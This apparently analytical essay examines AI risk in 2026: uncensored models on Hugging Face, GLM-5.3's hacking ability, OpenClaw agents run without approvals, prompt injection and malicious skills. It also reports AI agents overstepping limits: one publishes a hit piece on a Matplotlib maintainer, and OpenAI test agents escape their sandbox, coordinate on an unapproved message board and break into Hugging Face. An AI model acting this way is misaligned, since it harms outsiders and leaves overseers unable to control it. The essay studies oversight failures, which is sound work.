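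Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and that many were still there in November. Most of them may not break the policy, because removing a model's refusals does not prove that the person who did it designed the result for attacks.

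In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same creator's other uncensored models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could get after accepting some conditions. It also left up other people's models whose descriptions promoted them for attacks. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

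A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to enforce when the main evidence is the creator's own description, because creators then have a reason to choose a blander name without changing the model. Civitai had a similar problem when it judged models of actresses by their sample pictures. But the creators of the models Stokel-Walker found had not disguised them this way, so Hugging Face could have acted on many of them without settling difficult questions about intent.

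The company did remove uncensored models that put the people who downloaded them at risk. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five malicious uploads that a security firm discovered, at least four of which were presented as uncensored models. Two contained a program that infected Windows computers, and three were designed to trick AI agents into running a harmful script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29. It may have treated these uploads differently because hidden malware is much easier to judge than a model's possible uses. But the result is similar to that on Bugtraq and Nexus Mods, where the clearest rules protected the sites' own users.

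Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the models were "a natural magnet for the bad guys." He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought supplying ready-made models to everyone was different. He also acknowledged that the models were useful to security professionals looking for flaws, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, did not think the benefits justified the risk.

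Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research with colleagues helped establish the science behind one way of removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He would like researchers to look for a middle ground between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions. A model between those extremes might help a novelist write violent scenes but still refuse to produce malware. It would address many of Hartford's complaints about needless refusals, but it would still conflict with his claim that a machine should do whatever its owner asks.

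### The marginal-risk test

Whether Hugging Face should host these models depends partly on how much harm they add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what was already possible. An analyst names a specific threat, then estimates how common it would be without the release and how well existing defenses work. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the release adds, judges how easily defenders could respond, and must state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little evidence to estimate the added risk.

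To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of online fraud. With search engines, ordinary chatbots and older open models, 200 of them could attempt it, and banks would stop half, so 100 frauds would succeed. A hobbyist then publishes an uncensored model that raises the number of attempts to 260. If banks still stop half, 130 frauds succeed. The model's marginal harm is 30 frauds, not 130, because the other 100 would have happened without it.

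The figure depends on what defenders do. If the banks use the same model to test their systems and can then stop 65 percent of attempts, 91 frauds succeed, fewer than before the release. If they are slow to adapt, the harm may last for years.

The measured increase in risk also depends on the starting point. Suppose ten hobbyists each publish a model that adds 15 attempts to the original 200. Each can truthfully say their model made little difference, yet together they have added 150 attempts. An analyst who counts every earlier release as background will keep finding small increases, as flight reviewers did before Challenger. The marginal-risk test is still useful for deciding whether one release matters, but someone also has to measure the total increase from a fixed date.

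NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's program to a person planning scam calls. These anecdotes show that people with bad intentions want these models, but not that the models enabled them to do harm they could not have done before.

Some threats may not be what their sellers describe. In 2023, criminals could buy access to WormGPT, a chatbot whose seller said it was based on EleutherAI's GPT-J and had no restrictions. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI has argued that the threat from WormGPT was fraudulent. She had a stake in the question because her group made GPT-J, but the seller also stood to gain by making the product sound dangerous. The ransomware claim on Hugging Face also comes from people promoting their own model. However, WormGPT is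 weak evidence about 2026 models because GPT-J was a small model from 2021.

### What GLM-5.3 added

GLM-5.3 is a better test because researchers measured what it could do. In August 2026, its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced that it would withhold the parameters for two weeks to strengthen the model's security controls (Axios, *A chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai then published the parameters under a license with almost no conditions.

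On September 29, Anthropic published its own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes the results.

| Task in Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
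| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of an open-source program | 4 percent of 100 tasks | 6 percent of 100 tasks |

GLM-5.2, the previous version, had failed every task in the second row. Separately, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

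This is good evidence that the release expanded what the public could do. Few people could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could cut them off. The companies with restricted access had used the intervening months to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, so the added risk depends on how many of them the software's makers had patched before GLM-5.3 came out. Fasano and colleagues note that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

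The study is less informative about the hobbyists who altered GLM-5.3 afterward. Anthropic's testers used simple techniques to get past the original safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. A skilled attacker therefore gains little from someone else's uncensored copy, and most of the added risk came from Z.ai's decision to publish the model. An unskilled attacker gains more from such a copy, as Woodward suggested. Z.ai and the hobbyists can still blame each other, because Z.ai did include safeguards and the hobbyists only removed what others could have removed.

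Anthropic sells access to closed models, which gives it a reason to emphasize the dangers of open ones. But a US government center had assessed GLM-5.3 earlier in September and also found it exceptionally capable for an open-weight model. Closed models are misused too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations involving cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers only the cases Anthropic caught, but no one can catch misuse this way when a model runs on someone else's computer.

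The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Blanco (2026). In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The finding does count against predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, so the absence of known cases does not show that the model added no harm.

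Once a closed model can find serious flaws, defenders may have only months before hobbyists have an uncensored model with similar abilities. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

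The political dispute had begun before GLM-5.3 appeared. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models, and reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using such models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, compares open models to the open-source software that supports most of the internet and many US military systems. It also argues that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders.

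Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although their businesses still depended on closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models to decline. Nvidia sells the chips used to run both open and closed models, and has since bought Hugging Face.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on July 27. *Our position on open-weights models* denies that Anthropic ever called for a ban and describes open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. Amodei argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. He wanted limits on China's access to advanced chips and on companies that train models by copying the outputs of stronger ones. He also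 proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

He disagreed with the letter mainly over whether openness favors defenders. He thought biology might be especially dangerous, because a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defenses took years. Software companies, by contrast, can use a model to find flaws and then patch them. The balance may therefore differ between threats, which is also why Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to consider a specific threat.

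Critics thought Anthropic's denial was misleading. Masnick (2026) ended the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* with "It just wants to ban everything that makes them good." *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) also argued that the company's conditions amounted to a ban. More broadly, *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) argued that fears of open-weight models were at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety.

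The critics' objection is strongest for the most capable models. If a model must keep its safeguards after release to pass a test, and people can remove the safeguards from any open model, then no dangerous open model could pass. Amodei anticipated this objection, saying that weaker models would be exempt and that new training methods might make open models safer. Casper reports that careful selection of training data has made models about ten times more resistant to tampering, but not enough to withstand a sustained effort.

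To estimate the risk of an open release, testers could not examine only the original model. They would also have to remove its refusals, as hobbyists do after release, and measure how dangerous the altered model is. A model that failed this test might never be released openly, but the test could not affect models already in circulation. Weidmann is preparing instead for the possibility that Hugging Face and similar sites will delete uncensored models, and is working to keep his program available if they do.

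## Hobbyists who give AI agents wide access to their computers

Hobbyists who let AI agents run freely on their own computers put themselves at risk first, unlike people who publish uncensored models, who mainly endanger strangers. Many of these hobbyists know the risk. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry was repeating the pattern Vaughan had described at NASA. Within two months, developers were rushing to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its owner's computer.

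### Why agents are risky

In *2025*, his review of that year in AI, the programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The tools might include a web browser, an email account and the computer's command line. A chatbot can suggest a command for deleting old files, but an agent can run it, read the result and decide what to do next.

An agent is most dangerous when it reads text from outside sources, holds private data and can act. The model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from those in the page. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, putting instructions in text that the agent is likely to read. An agent that reads only public pages and can't send anything can leak little, but one that also has its owner's passwords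 and email account might send the passwords to a stranger when the owner only asked for a summary of a page.

Most coding agents, which write and run software, ask the user to confirm almost every action by default. Users can turn these confirmations off, which they call YOLO mode, for "you only live once." In OpenAI's agent Codex, the setting's official name begins with "dangerously," but users can type "yolo" instead. A safer way to avoid interruptions is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and systems it can reach. Willison points out that agents on a company's servers can skip approvals because there is no personal computer for them to damage.

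### Uneventful runs as evidence

Rehberger's essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, is mostly about companies. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Rehberger argues that vendors treat model output as reliable although models do not consistently follow instructions, particularly when an attacker is involved. Because most runs go well, companies relax or drop human oversight, then "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

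Willison applied the argument to individuals, including himself. At the end of 2025, he wrote that he ran agents without approvals "all the time" despite being deeply aware of the risks. He added that this had not harmed him yet, "and that's the problem." In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) described thinking "oh, it's fine" each time a run didn't wipe his computer. This is only one person's account, but it shows that expertise does not always prevent the habit. Unlike the NASA engineers, who came to accept the damage they saw, Willison still thinks the practice is unsafe.

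One user's record is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in every 100 runs. A user who completes 1,000 runs then has about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of seeing no serious failure. If 10,000 people each do the same, about 960 of them will have at least one, and the other 9,040 or so can honestly tell others they had no trouble. Even if the risk per run were 30 times higher, about one user in twenty would still complete 1,000 runs without a serious failure.

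These figures are invented, and they assume that failures are independent. That may be roughly true of accidents such as a deleted folder, but an attack can hit many people at once. Willison's worst case is a worm that spreads from one developer's computer to others through the software packages developers publish. A clean record is hardly any evidence that users are safe from an attack nobody has tried.

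Willison predicted in January that coding agents would have a "Challenger disaster" within a year, though he admitted that he made a similar prediction every six months and that it kept turning out wrong. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that he hoped to be wrong again. The danger may be smaller than he thinks, or users may have been lucky, but in either case each failed prediction makes the next one easier to dismiss.

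### What OpenClaw did by default

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can draft emails, coordinate schedules and answer customers. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a Singapore government case study, dates its release to November 2025 and describes explosive growth afterward. Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna, and by the end of January it had been renamed twice. Padmanabhan's *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (2026) reports that Steinberger was already warning in the documentation that running an agent so close to the operating system had serious implications.

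In their security guide, as it stood in May 2026, OpenClaw's developers frankly warned users that the software was "both a product and an experiment," that no setup was perfectly secure, and that nobody had solved prompt injection. Yet by default OpenClaw ran commands on the owner's computer without asking. The documentation page *Exec approvals* used the name YOLO for this behavior. The developers called it "intentional UX," a deliberate choice about the user's experience, and did not consider it a vulnerability in itself. The sandbox was also optional.

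Other defaults were stricter. The agent ignored messages from unknown senders until the owner approved them, and it accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. OpenClaw therefore restricted who could give the agent orders much more tightly than it restricted what the agent could do. The developers pointed out that these checks do not stop instructions hidden in a web page or email that the owner asks the agent to read.

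OpenClaw ran without approvals by default, whereas most coding agents require them unless the user relaxes a setting. Drift may explain how OpenClaw's developers became comfortable with this default, but a new user could run the agent without approvals from the first day.

The guide advised users to start with the least access that worked and "widen it as you gain confidence." This is good advice if the confidence comes from testing, but many users will probably gain it from runs in which nothing went wrong, the kind of evidence Rehberger distrusts.

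Some users had thought carefully about the risk. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* quotes one who reasoned that "all delegation involves risk." A human assistant could run off with his credit card or fall for an impersonator, and he was trading those risks for prompt injection, model errors and his own configuration mistakes. He admitted that he could get hurt and that it might be his own fault, so he was not making excuses in Sykes and Matza's sense. But his comparison leaves out that a trick that works on one copy of OpenClaw may work on thousands, rather than harming a single employer as fooling a human assistant would.

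Others may have given OpenClaw more authority than they realized, a risk that Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, described to Fortune (2026). The agent chooses when to use its add-ons and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can have large effects.

### Malicious add-ons and disputed reports

These add-ons, known as skills, caused trouble early on. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between January 27 and February 1. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17 percent of the skills it analyzed from the first few weeks. That figure does not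 measure how many people installed the malicious skills.

OpenClaw also ended up on the computers of people who had not agreed to install it. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack involving Cline, an AI coding assistant, that began with a prompt injection and installed rogue copies of OpenClaw, with full access, on thousands of systems. This resembles the disaster Willison had predicted, but he evidently did not count it, since he still described the prediction as open in August.

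Steinberger thought many reported problems were not real. In a post on OpenClaw's blog, he counted 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The project had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labeled critical, it had closed 95. He mocked reports whose main finding was that the agent runs commands, which it is designed to do.

Many of these reports were probably worthless, like those that led Stenberg to end curl's bounty. But the count also depends on what the project accepts as a vulnerability. Under its rules, maintainers usually took no action on a report of prompt injection unless the finder also showed a way around a formal barrier, such as a login, a sandbox or an access rule. The agent had no approval prompts or sandbox by default, so hidden instructions could do serious damage without bypassing either, and the project might still close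 the report as invalid.

Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He complained that they had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad command-line access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users normally get. He was right that disabling guardrails made the test less typical, and that the project advised against sharing an agent with people its owner doesn't trust. But according to the project's documentation, agents had command-line access by default, with no approval prompts or sandbox.

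### What the project changed

In February, OpenClaw began scanning every skill on its marketplace and blocking those flagged as malicious. The project also appointed a security adviser. It conceded in its announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet," because a skill can misdirect an agent in ordinary language without containing any malware.

By spring, Steinberger reported fixes for faulty logins, sandbox escapes and mistakes in the approval system. A second person was helping him prepare releases. Some changes removed features for ordinary users to protect companies where several people shared an agent. The project later became a nonprofit foundation, and the security firm Trail of Bits audited its code, according to OpenClaw's list of blog posts.

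These changes did not make agents ask for approval by default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced an optional mode that applies the owner's rules first, then reviews low-risk commands the rules don't cover, and keeps a person involved. The developers admitted that skipping all approvals was too blunt to be the only good choice for everyday use, but wrote, "We are not changing the default today." They said they might change it if the new mode proved useful, but they wanted to protect people without removing "operator choice."

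A safer default would still have let owners switch the approvals off. It would have made the most difference to people who never look at the settings, who are also the least likely to have chosen the risk deliberately.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Owners can accept the risk an agent poses to their own files, but an agent with its own online accounts can also harm people who never agreed to any risk. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. As Willison (2026) recounts, the agent was responding to a task labeled "Good first issue," a label projects use for work that suits newcomers. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that the task was open only to human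 contributors and that Matplotlib's volunteers were already dealing with a large volume of AI-generated code.

Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice, though it later apologized. Shambaugh thought a person who found the post would be confused but might check the facts with him. He worried more about what another AI agent would conclude from it.

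Shambaugh had another reason to worry when Ars Technica published an article about the incident with quotations he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot to collect quotations from his site, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot had made some up. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent was an OpenClaw instance in a sandbox with separate accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The operator switched between several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did, and left it running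 for six days after the attack without explaining why.

Outsiders can't easily check how much a person directed the agent. In *Misaligned PRs*, Matt mentioned a worry that people were now pretending to be bots, although he thought a comment he had seen about the affair looked like a real bot's work. He thought misbehaving agents were "breaking containment."

Other developers defended Shambaugh's right to refuse the change. jmason.ie (2026) asked where people had got the idea that a project must accept every contribution, and called for maintainers to have leeway to run projects with "taste and discernment." Shambaugh was applying an existing Matplotlib rule that reserved the task for people. But the rule governed only what entered the project, and closing a request has almost no consequences for an anonymous operator. Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*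 suggests that if agents took over actuaries' volunteer work, other volunteers would probably identify and discipline whoever had created the agents.

### How often users skip approval

The best data on approvals come from a February 2026 Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 or more, the figure was over 40 percent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's caution that part of the rise may come from people changing the default settings to suit their preferences.

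The comparison also covers only people who joined after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives more detail.

| Claude Code users in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
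| Permission requests that users approved | 97 percent |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39 percent |
| Interactive sessions that began with approvals switched off | 25 percent |
| Users who had ever bypassed approvals or told the agent to stop asking about commands | 62 percent |

Users could approve 97 percent of requests without being careless, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

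The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that the requests worked badly. Willison accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real," but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the replacement.

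### Learning or complacency

Experienced users may have good reasons to relax. In Anthropic's February study, they interrupted the agent at a rate of about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. That might be a better use of attention than approving every command. Claude Code had also improved. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

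If people catch only about one in seven dangerous commands, they lose little protection when they stop approving commands one by one. Users often reject plans, which suggests that they still pay attention when a decision calls for their judgment.

Experience teaches people much more about some dangers than others. Willison distinguishes accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, from prompt injection. A user whose agent deletes a folder will probably notice and learn from it, but one whose agent leaks a password may never find out, or may never connect the theft with the agent. Even after a thousand sessions, a user may be a good judge of the agent's ordinary mistakes and still know almost nothing about how well it resists attack.

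Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, rising smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that models could already handle more independence than users were giving them. It is also what one would expect if users became more trusting simply because nothing had gone wrong.

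To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record what each agent could access. People who had learned to judge the risk would mostly skip approvals in sandboxes or on projects they could restore, and still require them on computers that held passwords or customer data, while complacent users would skip approvals everywhere.

The interruption rate measures how often people stop an agent, but not whether they stop it at the right moments. To test that, researchers could also place harmless imitations of dangerous actions in the real work of users who had agreed to take part. If experienced users caught more of the imitations than beginners, even without approving each command, that would be good evidence of skill. It would also help to know whether people go back to approving commands after an agent nearly causes harm, and for how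 long.

The fall in refusals from 17 to 5 percent is the closest to such a test so far. It suggests complacency, because the command was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared. But the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

Willison has decided to rely less on people staying vigilant. In August he wrote that he would try harder to find a productive way to run agents without giving them access to data or tools that could cause harm.

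## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Like the hobbyists who use OpenClaw, frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models) sometimes run agents with few restrictions. They do this to learn what a new model can do before they release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. No one at OpenAI had told them to, but staff had seen warning signs since late May and had let the testing continue.

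OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software, so it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

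### What OpenAI saw and decided

Most of what the public knows about the warnings comes from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both of which OpenAI published on August 26, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | OpenAI describes no response |
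| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 4 to 7 | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, tightened access and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
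| July 19 to 21 | Another alert, then evidence that OpenAI's own models were responsible | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, less than seven weeks after the first warning. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in for another week.

The company was also slow to acknowledge the warnings. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention what staff had seen in May and June. In August, the technical report conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The blog post published the same day said the signals "should have" done so, which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

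### Whether the warnings came to seem normal

The decision on June 27 is the best evidence of what Vaughan calls normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers found erosion in the shuttle's seals reassuring once they could explain and predict it. OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to its source, and the test went on. They may have assumed that knowing the source meant the activity was safe. The test's purpose made this mistake easy, because staff expect a model to behave like an intruder when they have asked it to attack software. On an ordinary office network, the same alert would have suggested a real intruder.

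The restart on July 7 also resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying. OpenAI repaired the service the agents had taken over and reported the flaw to the software's maker, as coordinated disclosure requires, but it resumed testing before it understood what the agents' behavior implied. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

However, normalization of deviance requires a standard that weakens over time. NASA kept written records of how much damage it would accept, and the amount grew over several years. OpenAI has published only one decision to let a test continue after an alert, and no rule about how much unapproved activity was tolerable. Its responders also took the compromised service offline on the day they investigated it. People who had come to see such events as routine would be less likely to do that, but the responders may have been reacting to the damaged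 service rather than the agents' conduct.

After the incident, OpenAI searched its records and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems during one training run. OpenAI says it discovered this trend in hindsight, which would mean staff had not become used to it as it developed. The parallel with NASA would be close if staff had watched the rate rise and accepted each increase.

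### Whether the warnings reached the right people

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits the July restart better. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board when they dealt with the outage, and did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. But one team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the responders on June 27 had also found it.

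The June alert came only eight days before the July investigation. Thiokol's warning about cold weather was lost almost as quickly at NASA, and both warnings could have been lost without anyone hiding them.

OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on July 17 also suggests that knowledge of the earlier warnings was scattered. Someone who knew about all of them might have wondered whether OpenAI's models were behind the attack, but the company asked only whether it was a victim. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, since Hugging Face had not yet identified the attacker.

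The way OpenAI divided its work may have contributed to the missed warnings. Security staff look for intruders and faulty software, while alignment researchers study why a model does things its developers did not intend. A security responder could repair the service without asking why the agents had attacked it. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents.

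The structural secrecy explanation relies heavily on OpenAI's own statement about what its leaders did not know. That statement covers only the leaders responsible for incident response, and it does not make clear whether anyone had tried to tell them. Structural secrecy also explains June 27 poorly, because the responders that day had the important facts and could have recommended stopping the test.

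### Whether the procedures were simply poor

OpenAI mostly attributes the missed warnings to weak procedures for escalating them to people with more authority. It has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. This suggests that staff had to rely on their own judgment in June.

The alerts of June 27 and July 19 support this explanation. Responders traced both to the same type of test, but they let it continue in June and began stopping it within about five and a half hours in July. The comparison is imperfect because the agents had gained much more control by July 19. Still, if a rule had barred agents from communicating without permission and required staff to pause any test in which they did, staff would have had to pause the test in June.

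OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on the tests that led to the break-in, although it already used them to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on June 27.

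Testers who want to measure a model's full abilities have a good reason to disable a filter that makes it refuse to attack software, since the filter would lower its score. That goal is a much weaker reason to run the test without a monitor, which can watch the model without interfering.

Poor procedures probably explain more of the public record than the other two explanations do, but the three can overlap. Without a clear rule, on-call staff must decide for themselves what is abnormal, and their judgment may shift as they see more tests. Blaming poor procedures also doesn't explain why OpenAI had such weak ones for its riskiest tests.

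### Warnings that reached executives

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in. They were concerned that the company was not adequately monitoring or securing its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper that no new security measures followed.

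In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the investigation, 杨 (2026) adds that current employees and independent security researchers considered the exchange typical of OpenAI. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety reports seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and has slowed some development work.

Structural secrecy cannot explain why executives did not act on a warning they had received and answered. But the emails were about monitoring in general and do not show that executives knew what one team saw in late May or what responders found on June 27. Executives may have known that monitoring was weak without knowing that agents were already breaking the rules.

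If the Times is right, executives put a deadline ahead of fixing a known weakness. Vaughan found no such deliberate risk-taking at NASA, and OpenAI's executives may also have believed the tests were safe, since the company had tested the barriers around its models and thought they worked. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) treats the emails as proof of greed and calls for new management. The published passages show that speed mattered a lot, but not how dangerous the executives thought the tests were.

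### What the record leaves out

Outside investigators examined the break-in but not the decisions that preceded it. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who spent six days at the company. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI overlooked this much activity in less than a week.

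Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents during training. They looked mainly at events from July 7 to 13, so they could not determine why staff had let testing continue in June.

The terms also limited the investigators' independence. They took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report except the general terms of the arrangement. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also admit that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the pressure helps readers judge those conclusions.

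Press coverage identified other omissions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its instructions to the agents. More importantly here, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Vaughan could draw on such reasoning in NASA's archives.

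Similar records from OpenAI would show whom the team told in late May, whether anyone objected on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7. Records of how staff had handled earlier alerts from similar tests would be especially useful. The June decision would look like drift if staff had already dismissed ten such alerts, whereas a single misjudgment would be more likely if this was the first they had seen.

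Some of this may still become public. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing records of its own tests and encouraged other laboratories to do the same.

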